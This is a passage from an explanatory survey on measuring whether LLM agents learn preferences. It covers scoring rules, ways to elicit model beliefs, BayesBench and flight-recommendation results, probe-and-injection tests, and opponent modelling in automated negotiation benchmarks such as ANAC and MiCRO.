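Chance can also make a good offer fail. In PrefBench, the most a buyer will pay varies randomly from round toround, so a price that is sensible on average may be too high in a given round. The buyer may then leave before the seller can lower it.

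In the chip-trading game, Qian and colleagues included agents that updated their beliefs about the other players by Bayes' rule and proposed whatever trade had the highest expected gain. The other players often rejected these proposals, but groups of these agents still achieved 74% to 80% of the possible gains, more than people or LLMs did. Falling short of 100% doesn't prove that the agents reasoned badly, because no method of bargaining with private information can guarantee both that the players find the best trades and that honesty is in their interest.

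An agent can also understand its opponent's preferences correctly and fail to benefit. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs information about the other side's preferences and found that the LLMs modelled those preferences accurately but did not reliably get better deals.

### Is the outcome all that matters?

If an agent keeps finding good flights for a traveller, asking whether it has learned anything may seem pointless, because the traveller only wants a good flight and doesn't need the agent's beliefs to be accurate.

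Judging an agent by its score alone is right if the score measures what the user cares about, the test is large enough to rule out chance, and the agent will keep facing the same mix of users, options and opponents. In that case, the agent may be right to learn nothing, because answering a question can be more trouble for the user than the answer is worth.

Trying to learn a user's preferences can even make answers worse. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested 21 LLMs that could question a simulated user before answering. In 29% of cases, trying to personalise the answer made it fit the user less well than a generic one. A company choosing between a model that personalises and one that gives everybody the same answer should compare their results, and might reasonably choose the second.

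But a success rate may not measure what users care about. The earlier booking that was worth −10 to the eighth type succeeds with 87.5% of travellers but is a loss on average.

The argument also fails when the mix of users changes. If the eighth type grows from one traveller in eight to one in two, the agent's success rate falls from 87.5% to 50%. An agent that asks travellers whether they are the eighth type would still identify them. The two agents could have had nearly identical scores before the change, so nobody could have predicted the drop from those scores alone.

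When the options change, such as when the usual booking sells out, an agent that only knew the booking was popular has no basis for choosing among the flights that are left, but one that has learned which features the traveller cares about can rank them.

In bargaining, opponents may change how they bargain in response to the agent. Qian and colleagues warn that people may bargain more aggressively once they realise they are dealing with an LLM that gives in easily. PrefBench's buyers never do this, since each negotiation is separate, but a dealer's repeat customers could learn to refuse the first price.

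## How can an agent's beliefs be measured?

A good outcome is weak evidence of learning, so a tester may want to examine the agent's belief directly. The tester must first get a set of probabilities from the agent, then judge how good they are. The second step uses the same mathematics wherever the probabilities came from, so it makes sense to explain it first.

### Scoring a belief

Suppose a traveller has answered "no" to the question "are you the eighth type?", which leaves seven equally likely types. One agent honestly reports a probability of 1/7 for each. Another puts 0.9 on a single type and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other six. If that type happens to be the right one, the second agent looks very skilled.

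A *scoring rule* gives each report a penalty once the true type is known. The *log loss* depends only on q, the probability the agent gave to the true type:

log loss = −log₂ q(true type)

The honest agent loses 2.81 bits whichever type is true. The confident agent loses 0.15 bits one time in seven and 5.91 bits the other six times, so it loses 5.08 bits on average.

The *Brier score* adds up the squared errors over all the types, where the outcome is 1 for the true type and 0 for the others:

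Brier score = Σ (q(type) − outcome)²

The honest agent scores 0.86 every time. The confident one scores 0.01 when it is right and 1.78 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.53. The Brier score never exceeds 2, but log loss is infinite if the agent gave the true type a probability of zero, so one such mistake makes the average infinite.

Both rules are *proper*, meaning that an agent minimises its expected penalty by reporting exactly what it believes. Some natural-looking rules are improper. Suppose an agent's score is the probability it gave to the truth, and the agent is 60% sure that price matters. Reporting 60% scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while reporting 100% scores 0.6, so the test rewards exaggeration. Counting correct top guesses is flawed in a different way, because it can't distinguish the two agents above, which would each be right one time in seven.

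An agent is *calibrated* if the things it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. An agent can be calibrated without learning anything. If it hears that price matters and still gives each of the eight original travellers a probability of 1/8, it is perfectly calibrated over many travellers. Its log loss is 3 bits, compared with 2 bits for an agent that updates correctly. The 1-bit difference is the information gain from the traveller's answer. In general, if the prior is right, updating by Bayes' rule lowers the expected log loss by exactly the expected information gain.

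When a Bayesian reference is available, the tester can compare the agent's probabilities with it directly. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences, or the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two match. The confident agent is 0.76 away from the even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the extra log loss the agent should expect from using its own probabilities q when the reference p is right:

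KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(type) × log₂(p(type) ÷ q(type))

For the confident agent, this is about 2.3 bits (5.08 − 2.81). Both measures work on a single report, whereas a score against the true type has to be averaged over many cases to reduce the effect of luck. Neither measure penalises an agent for failing to tell apart types that cannot be distinguished from the feedback.

### Five ways to obtain the probabilities

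| Method | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for probabilities | Only the model's text | Information that affects its actions but not its statements |
| Read the probabilities of answer tokens | Access to those probabilities | Beliefs outside the listed options, or that form only during reasoning |
| Read the written reasoning | The reasoning text | Anything the model doesn't write down |
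| Decode internal activations | The model's weights | Information the decoder can't read, and whether the model uses what it can |
| Infer from choices | Many choices and an assumption about payoffs | Differences that change no choice |

Asking an agent what it believes is the simplest method and works with any model. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* adds that asking lets the model reason before giving a number.

 

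When an agent is asked how likely it thinks something is, the probability it states doesn't necessarily determine its other outputs. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that when an LLM states how likely it is to make each choice, those probabilities differ from the ones its actual choices imply.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to check stated beliefs in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked LLMs for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked what to do about the same patient. If the stated probability contained everything the model had inferred about the condition, also knowing its action shouldn't help predict whether the patient had it. Across four medical settings the action did help, so the stated probabilities left out some of what the models had inferred, though only a little for the strongest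 models. A second check is whether actions shift consistently as the stated probability rises. Neither check requires the tester to know what the model values. The first is not enough alone, because an agent that reports random numbers and acts at random would pass it.

Reading *answer tokens* measures an LLM's beliefs without relying on the model to describe its own uncertainty. An LLM gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The tester labels the possible answers A, B, C and so on, and reads the probability of each letter. Models may favour a letter whatever it stands for, so *BayesBench* rotates the options until each has appeared once in every position, then averages the results.

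Suppose a model's belief in heads is 0.6, but it adds 0.1 to the probability of whichever option is labelled A. The tester reads 0.7 when heads is A and 0.5 when heads is B, and the average recovers the true 0.6. Averaging works for any number of options if the bias adds a fixed amount at each position, because those amounts must sum to zero. Five options take five queries, compared with 120 to try every order. But if the bias tripled the odds of option A instead, a belief of 0.9 would be read as 0.96 and 0.75, and the average would be 0.86 rather than 0.9.

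Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are the better measure. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that found stated confidence less reliable and more often overconfident. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) cites earlier work that found stated probabilities better calibrated for chat models. On 191 difficult science questions, *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar trends with both methods, but more variation with token probabilities. A tester therefore can't assume that either method is more accurate for a new model.

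Both methods can also miss how an agent's beliefs about different features depend on each other. Qiu and colleagues asked about each flight feature separately and multiplied the answers, which assumes that the features are independent. This approach would not have detected the mistaken agent that thought a traveller cared about either both duration and stops or neither, because that agent gave each feature a probability of 1/2, the same as the correct belief.

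If a model's written reasoning contains a remark such as "this user probably prefers cheap flights", the tester has to decide what number "probably" stands for. People attach widely varying numbers to such words, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites evidence that an LLM's interpretation of them shifts with what it already believes about the statement. A belief measured at the start of reasoning also may not be the one behind the final answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, stopped models partway through their reasoning, started separate continuations from the same point and measured the belief in each. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning.

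The fourth method uses the model's internal computation. At each step, an LLM represents the text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers train a simple formula, called a *linear probe*, to predict something from those numbers, such as the reference's belief. A probe may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, and it may find information the model never uses. Yamin and colleagues also point out that training a probe requires labelled examples, which bring in outside information and make it harder to call the result the model's own belief.

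A single choice gives only a bound on an agent's belief, and that bound depends on what we assume the agent values. For example, the booking is worth 1 to seven types of traveller and −10 to the eighth. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the safe option instead if it gives the eighth type a probability above 1/11, or 9.1%. If the agent treats the bad outcome as −20, the cut-off falls to 4.8%.

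Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and others about decisions or bets with different payoffs. There were 500 cases each on kidney disease, the hidden roles in games of Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. From some of a model's answers they inferred a single number, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Less capable models were much less predictable. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of this underlying belief, especially in highly capable models. The method tests whether a model's answers agree with one another, so a model that was consistently wrong could still do well.

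### BayesBench: a better guess about the user, a worse forecast

*BayesBench*, released in June 2026, uses rotated answer tokens to track a model's beliefs through a conversation. It has four tasks: estimating a coin's bias, predicting a user's film rating, judging who is at fault in a social conflict, and deciding how urgent a patient's symptoms are. Only the coin and film tasks have an exact Bayesian reference. The researchers tested seven models: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion.

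In the coin task, the reference starts with every bias equally likely, and its probability of heads on the next flip is (heads + 1) ÷ (flips + 2). After 5 heads in 20 flips, that is 27%. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models told the coins apart better but often gave estimates too far towards 0 or 100%. The format also affected accuracy, with the smallest Qwen model off by 26 percentage points on average when it received one flip per message and by 15 when it received ten at a time.

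The film task has four types of user, derived from MovieLens ratings. The model sees 50 ratings from a new user, with labels in place of titles and genres so that it can't rely on knowing the films. It then gives probabilities for the user's type and for the user's rating of another film. The table gives the average total variation distance between these probabilities and the reference, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

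| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |

From the smallest to the largest Llama model, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the user's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the rating. Qwen shows the same pattern. Some distance was unavoidable because the models saw only each type's average rating for each film, while the reference used the full spread of ratings. But every model had the same information, so this can't by itself explain why larger models did worse on ratings.

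Overconfidence probably explains part of it. Suppose the reference gives one to five stars probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. A model that has learned nothing and gives each rating 20% is at a distance of 20 from the reference. A model that gives 100% to three stars, the most likely rating, is at a distance of 60. Both predict an average of three stars. A small model's low distance may therefore come more from spreading out its probabilities than from inferring the preferences well. Indeed, the models' average predictions generally improved or levelled off as ratings accumulated.

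The researchers also told each model which type it had judged most likely, then asked for the rating again. This improved some predictions, but modestly and unevenly. After each rating, the researchers added the model's latest guess about the type to the conversation as the model's own reply. This may have affected the beliefs they were measuring, because an early mistake could influence later answers.

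The other two tasks compare a passive conversation with an active one. In the passive version, the model receives the facts one at a time and only acknowledges them. In the active version, a simulated user tells the model the same facts and the model replies as an adviser. The social conflicts came from 100 posts on a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Models in active conversations gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault. This bias was strongest early in the conversation, and larger models reduced it as more evidence arrived.

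This made the models less accurate when the poster was at fault and more accurate when the poster was not, so average accuracy changed little for most of them and would not have revealed the bias on its own. In the medical task, when patients described their symptoms accurately, active conversation lowered the final probability of the correct urgency level by 0.05 to 0.17 for five of the seven models. The two largest models showed no clear change. A belief measured while a model passively reads evidence may therefore differ from the one it forms while talking to the person.

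These results come from open models from 2024 and may not hold for stronger ones. *BayesBench* also cautions that multiple-choice probes don't directly measure a model's internal belief.

### The flight task: recommendations and beliefs that disagree

In Qiu and colleagues' flight task, most off-the-shelf LLMs learned little from the user's choices. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B picked the right flight 37% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The best of the eight LLMs, Llama 3 70B, reached 58%. People who played the assistant reached 47%, and the Bayesian reference reached 81%. Giving Gemma 30 rounds instead of five didn't help.

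The researchers then trained three smaller models on 6,240 example conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian reference's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Training on the reference's guesses worked better. Gemma reached 76% with them, compared with 61% after training on the true answers. A likely reason is that early true answers depend on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed, so a model can't learn to derive them from the evidence, whereas the reference's guesses always follow from the evidence.

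The benefit carried over to tasks the models had not trained on. Gemma scored 66% on choosing hotels after training on the reference's guesses, compared with 53% after training on true answers. Its scores on shopping for real products were 73% and 61%, respectively.

To measure beliefs, the researchers asked each model to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, in a side branch that didn't affect the main conversation. They used the probabilities of the five answers to calculate the average preference for each feature, then picked the flight with the highest expected utility. The table compares the accuracy of these choices with that of the model's own recommendations.

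| Model and training | Model's own recommendation | Calculated from its measured belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no extra training | 37% | 48% |
| Gemma, true answers | 61% | 64% |
| Gemma, reference's guesses | 76% | 72% |
| Qwen, no extra training | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen, true answers | 53% | 36% |
| Qwen, reference's guesses | 68% | 36% |

The original Gemma didn't use all the information it had about the user when making recommendations. Its recommendation matched the one calculated from its own belief only 46% of the time. Even when the researchers gave it the reference's belief in words, it recommended the right flight only 38% of the time.

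The measurement method also affected the result. The calculated flights were right 48% of the time when the researchers read the original Gemma's answer tokens, but 41% of the time when they asked it to state its probabilities.

Qwen shows the opposite problem. Training it on the reference's guesses nearly doubled the accuracy of its recommendations, but its measured beliefs remained almost useless. A tester who only asked it about the user's preferences would have concluded that it had learned very little.

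### Four requirements for a Bayesian agent

Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internals of the same trained models in October 2026. They set four increasingly demanding requirements. The model should act like the Bayesian reference, represent the reference's beliefs internally, use those beliefs to make its recommendations, and turn them into choices by expected utility. The table gives their main results for Gemma.

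| What they measured | Trained on reference's guesses | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference's recommendation | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence of the decoded belief (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Response to an injected belief (0.5 means no response) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement gained by calculating the choice from the decoded belief | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The researchers also tested the first requirement by looking at the models' mistakes. When the model trained on the reference's guesses disagreed with the reference, it gave an average probability of 52% to the reference's second choice and 17% to its last choice. The other model's mistakes were less sensible, with averages of 48% and 26%. Changing the order of the user's earlier choices should not affect a Bayesian agent, and it made no significant difference to either model. This test is stricter than it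 sounds, because language models' predictions often depend on the order of the examples they see, as *Everything Is Prediction* notes.

For the second requirement, the researchers trained linear probes to recover the reference's belief before the final round. The probes started to work in the middle layers of both trained models and recovered far less from the original Gemma, which suggests that the information came from the models' training, not from the probes. However, when some of the user's choices were random, the decoded beliefs looked much too confident, perhaps because the researchers had trained the probes only on conversations without random choices.

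To test the third requirement, the researchers changed the model's belief. They averaged its activations over the 500 conversations in which the reference was most confident about a preference, such as for longer flights, then blended this average into the activations in a new conversation. If the model uses its belief, its recommendation should change only when the reference's would after the same change of belief, and should always change in those cases. The score averages the success rate on cases where the recommendation should change and the success rate on cases where it should not, so a model that never changes its recommendation gets 0.5.

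The model trained on the reference's guesses scored 0.77, while the one trained on true answers scored 0.52. Injecting random numbers of the same overall size had almost no effect, so the disturbance alone can't explain the result. The injection had to cover several layers and many tokens, which suggests that the model doesn't store its belief in one place. In the upper layers, the probes could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation, so finding a belief at some point in a model isn't evidence that the model uses it there.

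The researchers also swapped beliefs between the two models. Injecting beliefs from the model trained on the reference's guesses raised the other model's score from 0.52 to 0.61. The reverse swap lowered the better model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. The better model's beliefs helped the other model but didn't raise its score to 0.77, so the two must also differ in how they use beliefs.

For the fourth requirement, the researchers calculated exactly which flight was best given each model's decoded beliefs. For the model trained on the reference's guesses, this raised agreement with the reference by only 0.02, to 0.86, so that model was already choosing about as well as its decoded beliefs allowed. The other model's agreement rose by 0.09, to 0.78. This shrank the gap between the models from 0.15 to 0.08, so roughly half of the original gap came from how the weaker model used its beliefs and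 the rest from the beliefs themselves.

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the better model fully meets the first two requirements and partly meets the last two, while the other model meets only the first two, and less strongly. The evidence comes from one highly structured task and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The results for Qwen show the risk of relying on one method. When Qiu and colleagues asked the version trained on the reference's guesses what the user preferred, its answers led to the right flight only 36% of the time. When Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to decode the same model's beliefs, the resulting flights matched the reference's recommendation 80% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, but guessing would score about 33% on either. Injecting a new belief into Qwen had almost no effect on what it recommended, so it is still unclear whether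 Qwen uses the belief the probes found to make its recommendations.

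## Do more accurate opponent models win better deals?

Knowing an opponent's preferences is most useful when the two sides bargain over several issues at once. Suppose a buyer and a supplier have to agree on price ($100, $80 or $60), delivery (slow, medium or fast) and warranty (one, two or three years). On each issue, the supplier scores the options 1, 0.5 and 0, in that order, and the buyer scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. The supplier weights price at 0.6, delivery at 0.1 and warranty at 0.3. The buyer weights them at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

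A price of $100 with fast delivery and a one-year warranty is worth 0.6 to the buyer, the same as a price of $60 with medium delivery and the same warranty. But the first package is worth 0.9 to the supplier and the second only 0.35. A buyer that knows the supplier's weights will give up nothing by offering the first package, and the supplier is much more likely to accept it.

### Estimating weights from offers

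The supplier keeps its weights private, so the buyer needs an opponent model to estimate them from the supplier's offers. Frequency models and Bayesian models dominate the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly contest that began in 2010.

A frequency model infers an opponent's preferences by counting, on the assumption that negotiators hold firm on the issues they care about and keep asking for the options they like. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical version. Whenever an issue stays the same from one offer to the next, its score rises by 1 − t, where t is the share of the negotiating time that has passed, so early firmness counts for more than firmness near the deadline. An issue's estimated weight is its share of the total score. An option's estimated value is the number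 of times it has appeared, divided by the count for the most common option on that issue.

Here are the supplier's first five offers if it works through the packages from its favourite downwards:

| Time passed | Price | Delivery | Warranty | Issues that gain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | slow | 1 year | none yet |
| 0.2 | $100 | medium | 1 year | price and warranty, +0.8 |
| 0.4 | $100 | fast | 1 year | price and warranty, +0.6 |
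| 0.6 | $100 | slow | 2 years | price, +0.4 |
| 0.8 | $100 | medium | 2 years | price and warranty, +0.2 |

If all scores start at zero, price ends with 2.0, warranty with 1.6 and delivery with 0. The estimated weights are 0.56, 0.44 and 0, which rank the issues correctly. With these weights, the buyer's first package has an estimated value of 1.0 and the second 0.44, so the buyer correctly offers the first.

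If the supplier can name any whole-dollar price, with the same weights and strategy, a $1 price cut lowers the deal's value to the supplier by only 0.015, less than any change to delivery or warranty. Its first four offers are therefore $100, $99, $98 and $97, all with slow delivery and a one-year warranty. The fifth returns to $100 with medium delivery. Because the price has changed every time, the model gives it a weight of 0, with 0.47 on delivery and 0.53 on warranty. The model now estimates the supplier's value for the $60 package at 0.64 and for the $100 package at 0.53, so the buyer offers the $60 package, which the supplier likes much less. The supplier wasn't bluffing, but it broke the model's assumption by conceding in small steps on the issue it cared about most.

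A Bayesian model starts with a list of hypotheses about the opponent's preferences. According to the survey by Baarslag and colleagues, each hypothesis in Hindriks and Tykhonov's (2008) version combines a ranking of the issues with a simple shape for how the opponent values the options on each issue. Five issues can be ranked in 120 ways, and three possible shapes per issue would give 29,160 hypotheses. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore proposed a scalable variant that learns the weights and the shapes separately.

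To update these hypotheses, the model needs to assume how the opponent concedes. A common likelihood is

P(offer | hypothesis) ∝ exp(−(u − target)² ÷ 2σ²)

where u is what the offer would be worth to the opponent under the hypothesis, target is the utility the model assumes the opponent is aiming for at that moment, and σ is how much the offers vary around the target.

In the whole-dollar version, the supplier's fifth offer is $100 with medium delivery and a one-year warranty. It would be worth 0.95 to a supplier with the true weights, and 0.70 to one with the weights on price and delivery swapped. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the two hypotheses start at even odds. If the model assumes that the supplier has come down to 0.95 by now, the probability of the true weights rises to 96%. If it assumes faster concessions, down to 0.80, that probability falls to 35%. The conclusion depends on the assumed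 concession rate, for much the same reason that a buyer can't tell a high limit from slow bargaining. Hindriks and Tykhonov's original model reduces this risk by considering several concession patterns at once.

### One strategy, interchangeable models

The early competitions cast doubt on whether modelling opponents helped. *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2012) states that the top three agents in both 2010 and 2011 did not model their opponents, yet beat agents that did. This is too broad for 2011, because that year's winner, HardHeaded, had a frequency model, which the same study tests. Still, agents without a model had clearly done well.

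A competition compares whole agents, so the winner may have won because of its concessions, its rule for accepting offers or its opponent model. Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, separate an agent into these three parts so that researchers can change one and keep the others. Newer agents have the same problem. *GENEGO*, an LLM negotiator, combines a model of its partner's preferences with a ledger of past offers and a tit-for-tat rule, so we can't tell from its overall score how much the partner model contributes.

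For the 2012 study, the researchers took six opponent models from competition agents and put each into the same negotiating strategy. At each turn, the strategy set a target for its own utility, collected the packages worth about that much to it, and offered the one the model rated best for the opponent. The strategy had four versions, which conceded at different speeds. It played eight opponents in seven scenarios, each with between 27 and 188,160 possible packages.

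The comparison also included two reference versions, one with no opponent model and one with a "perfect model", which was given the opponent's true preferences. The researchers ran 17,920 matches, some with a real-time limit of three minutes and others with a limit on rounds but none on computing time. The table gives the average utility on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Opponent model | Three-minute limit | Unlimited time per round |
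|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded (frequency) | 0.7260 | 0.7196 |
| Agent X (frequency) | 0.7257 | 0.7191 |
| N.A.S.H. (frequency) | 0.7257 | 0.7192 |
| IAMhaggler (Bayesian) | 0.7178 | 0.7111 |
| Smith (frequency) | 0.7156 | 0.7199 |
| No model | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |
| Scalable (Bayesian) | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |

Under the three-minute limit, perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences added only 0.016. HardHeaded's model added 0.0135, or 84% of that, so this strategy had almost nothing more to gain from better knowledge. A tester who looked only at the 0.0135 might wrongly conclude that the model had learned very little.

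The small average also hides large differences between opponents. The gain from perfect knowledge was 0.068 against an agent called Gahboninho and 0.040 against IAMcrazyHaggler, but less than 0.01 against each of the other six. Those two opponents account for 84% of the total gain. Without them, the average gain would have been about 0.003, and opponent modelling would have appeared to have almost no benefit.

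The gain depended just as much on the scenario. Perfect knowledge added about 0.001 in the three smallest scenarios, which had at most 384 packages, and 0.041 in the largest, a travel scenario. A model also helped more when good packages were rare, meaning that the average package was far from the *Pareto frontier*, the set of deals where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. The correlation between this distance and the gain from the four best models was 0.78.

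Frequency models generally beat Bayesian ones, and speed was only part of the reason. The scalable Bayesian model was so slow that its real-time matches averaged 4,836 rounds, compared with 7,352 without a model, and it scored worse than using no model. With unlimited time it beat using no model but still trailed all four frequency models. Good estimates can also take too long to be worth using. Smith's frequency model was the best of the six with unlimited time, but it was slow, and under the three-minute limit it captured only about a fifth of the gain from perfect knowledge.

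The rest of the difference probably comes from the models' assumptions. IAMcrazyHaggler offers packages at random, which fits neither method's assumptions. Frequency models still gained 0.03 to 0.04 against it, while both Bayesian models did slightly worse than using no model. Baarslag and colleagues explain that a frequency model estimates that such an opponent likes everything it has offered about equally, which happens to be right. A Bayesian model treats the random offers as a pattern of concessions, and its estimate gets worse as more of them arrive.

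An imperfect model can gain more than the perfect one. Against the fastest-conceding opponent, Agent X's model gained 0.0036 and the perfect model 0.0022. A difference this small may be chance, but it could also be real. The strategy always offers the package its model rates best for the opponent, which isn't necessarily the best use of that information. Even the perfect model only describes the opponent's preferences and doesn't predict how it will bargain.

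### Winning without a model

*An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* (De Jonge, 2022) introduced MiCRO ("Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers"), a very simple strategy that showed how little is needed to do well in some of these scenarios. MiCRO ranks every package from best to worst for itself. Each time the opponent makes an offer it hasn't made before, MiCRO proposes the next package on its list. If the opponent repeats an earlier offer, MiCRO repeats one of its own. It accepts any offer at least as good as the worst package it is currently willing to propose.

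MiCRO responds to feedback by counting the different offers its opponent makes, but it never estimates what the opponent wants. It uses the content of an offer only to tell whether the offer is new and to decide whether to accept it.

De Jonge tested MiCRO against the top agents from the 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019 competitions, using scenarios from 2012 and 2013. MiCRO came first or tied for first each time, though often by a small margin. Against the 2018 agents, for example, it averaged 0.641 and the runner-up 0.636, excluding matches between copies of the same agent. In each group, MiCRO was also the best reply to itself, so if everyone used it, nobody could gain by switching to one of the other agents.

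The scenarios explain this. When two copies of MiCRO meet, they move down their lists at the same pace until some package is acceptable to both. If both sides rank a fair deal 20th, they reach it at the same time without knowing anything about each other. If one ranks it 6th and the other 50th, the first has to keep conceding while the second works through packages it prefers, and they may settle on something much better for the second.

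The competition scenarios happen to be close to the symmetrical case. The *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard definition of a fair deal, is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. De Jonge compared its utilities with those at which two copies of MiCRO could first agree. In 29 of the 35 scenarios from 2012 and 2013, the utilities were within 0.1 for both sides, and in 20 they were within 0.05.

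De Jonge still considers opponent modelling essential to automated negotiation, but he objects to conclusions that rest only on these scenarios. He recommends that researchers use harder ones or at least compare new agents with MiCRO. He did not design MiCRO for practical use or for bargaining with people.

Later results are mixed. In *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025) extended MiCRO to three parties. It averaged 0.814 against past winners and the next agent averaged 0.805, but the difference may not be statistically significant. They also report that MiCRO came 9th of 19 in the 2022 competition and 2nd of 15 in 2023.

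The runner-up in 2022 did have an opponent model. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent that combines a frequency model with a record of how each opponent conceded in the previous session. The agent finished 0.001 behind the winner. It came first in an unofficial rerun, after another team had fixed a bug in its own agent, and still came first when the organisers switched off the agents' learning mechanisms. Its high place is therefore weak evidence that learning made it strong.

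MiCRO's success shows that an agent can score highly in these scenarios without learning its opponent's preferences. It doesn't show that opponent models are useless, because this too is a comparison of whole agents. Baarslag and colleagues' results suggest that the early winners could have done better still with a frequency model. MiCRO itself would have little use for one, since it always proposes the next package on its list rather than choosing among several. A benchmark designer can check in advance whether knowing the opponent's preferences improves a strategy's score by running that strategy with no model and with a perfect one. If the scores are nearly equal, the benchmark can't reward good inference by that strategy.

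### Accuracy of what?

The 2012 study judged models by *performance measures*, such as the utility of the deals they led to. *Accuracy measures* instead compare the estimated preferences with the true ones. Accuracy is hard to measure fairly in live matches because each model influences its agent's offers, and those offers influence the opponent's replies, which the model uses as evidence. A fairer test gives every model the same recorded offers.

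The choice of accuracy measure matters because an agent may need only part of what a model estimates. Suppose three packages are equally good for the buyer and are worth 0.70, 0.65 and 0.40 to the supplier. One model estimates the supplier's values as 0.68, 0.69 and 0.40. Its typical error is under 0.03, but it ranks the second-best package first. Another model estimates 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, with a typical error of about 0.32, and ranks the best package first. An agent choosing among these packages needs only their order, but it needs accurate values for other decisions, such as judging whether the supplier would accept a package at all.

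Kuru and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy when they tested LLMs as opponent models. Four agents that conceded in humanlike ways played 60 negotiations of up to 20 rounds, in five scenarios with 240 to 625 packages. Eight LLMs and two frequency models then estimated each side's weights and values from its offers. The frequency models were the classical version and Scientist, which compares blocks of offers instead of single ones to reduce the effect of noise.

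*Rank correlation* measures how well the estimated order of all packages matches the true order, where 1 is a perfect match. The error is the root mean squared difference between estimated and true utilities. The table averages the published results over the five scenarios for the two frequency models and three of the LLMs.

| Model | Rank correlation (higher is better) | Error (lower is better) |
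|---|---|---|
| Classical frequency | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Scientist (frequency) | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.17 |

Kuru and colleagues conclude that LLMs outperform the older methods in most scenarios. However, the classical frequency model had a higher average rank correlation than all eight LLMs. Much of its lead came from the Island scenario, which has eight two-option issues and strongly opposed preferences. Its correlation there was 0.90. In a scenario about buying a car, o4-mini reached 0.80 and the classical model 0.71. The LLMs had a clearer advantage in estimating the sizes of the utilities, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest average error of all ten models.

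The prompt also helped the LLMs by giving them the frequency model's own assumptions: early offers reflect what the opponent really wants, and frequent changes mean an issue matters less. An LLM that applied these literally would misread the supplier with whole-dollar prices too. Newer LLMs may estimate better. The experiment tested only the estimates, so it doesn't show whether more accurate ones would have led to better deals.

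### Adding what the opponent says

An opponent's remarks can supply evidence that its offers lack. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026), an LLM turns each remark into a simple signal, such as "prefers this issue" or "opposes that option", and a Bayesian model combines the signal with the offer. The model assumes that a party stresses an issue with probability equal to that issue's share of the party's weights.

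This could correct the earlier mistake about the supplier, where a model that predicted faster concessions gave the true weights a probability of only 35%. Suppose the supplier says that price is important. The true weight on price is 0.6, and under the rival hypothesis it is 0.1, so the remark multiplies the odds of the true weights by six and raises their probability to 76%. If the supplier falsely stressed delivery instead, the probability would fall to 8%. Konishi and colleagues assume that remarks are broadly truthful and leave bluffing for future work.

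They tested the method on a negotiation about building a sports facility, with six parties, five issues and 24 rounds. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone, and 21 were acceptable to at least five parties, including the two with a veto. GPT-4.1 played every party in 500 negotiations per method. The table shows the results when every party used the method. The error is the mean squared error in the lead party's estimates of the other parties' scores.

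| How parties estimated preferences | All six agreed | At least five agreed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimate | 37% | 76% | not measured |
| LLM estimated the scores directly | 32% | 69% | 163 |
| Bayesian model, offers only | 56% | 92% | 189 |
| Bayesian model, offers and remarks | 62% | 89% | 159 |

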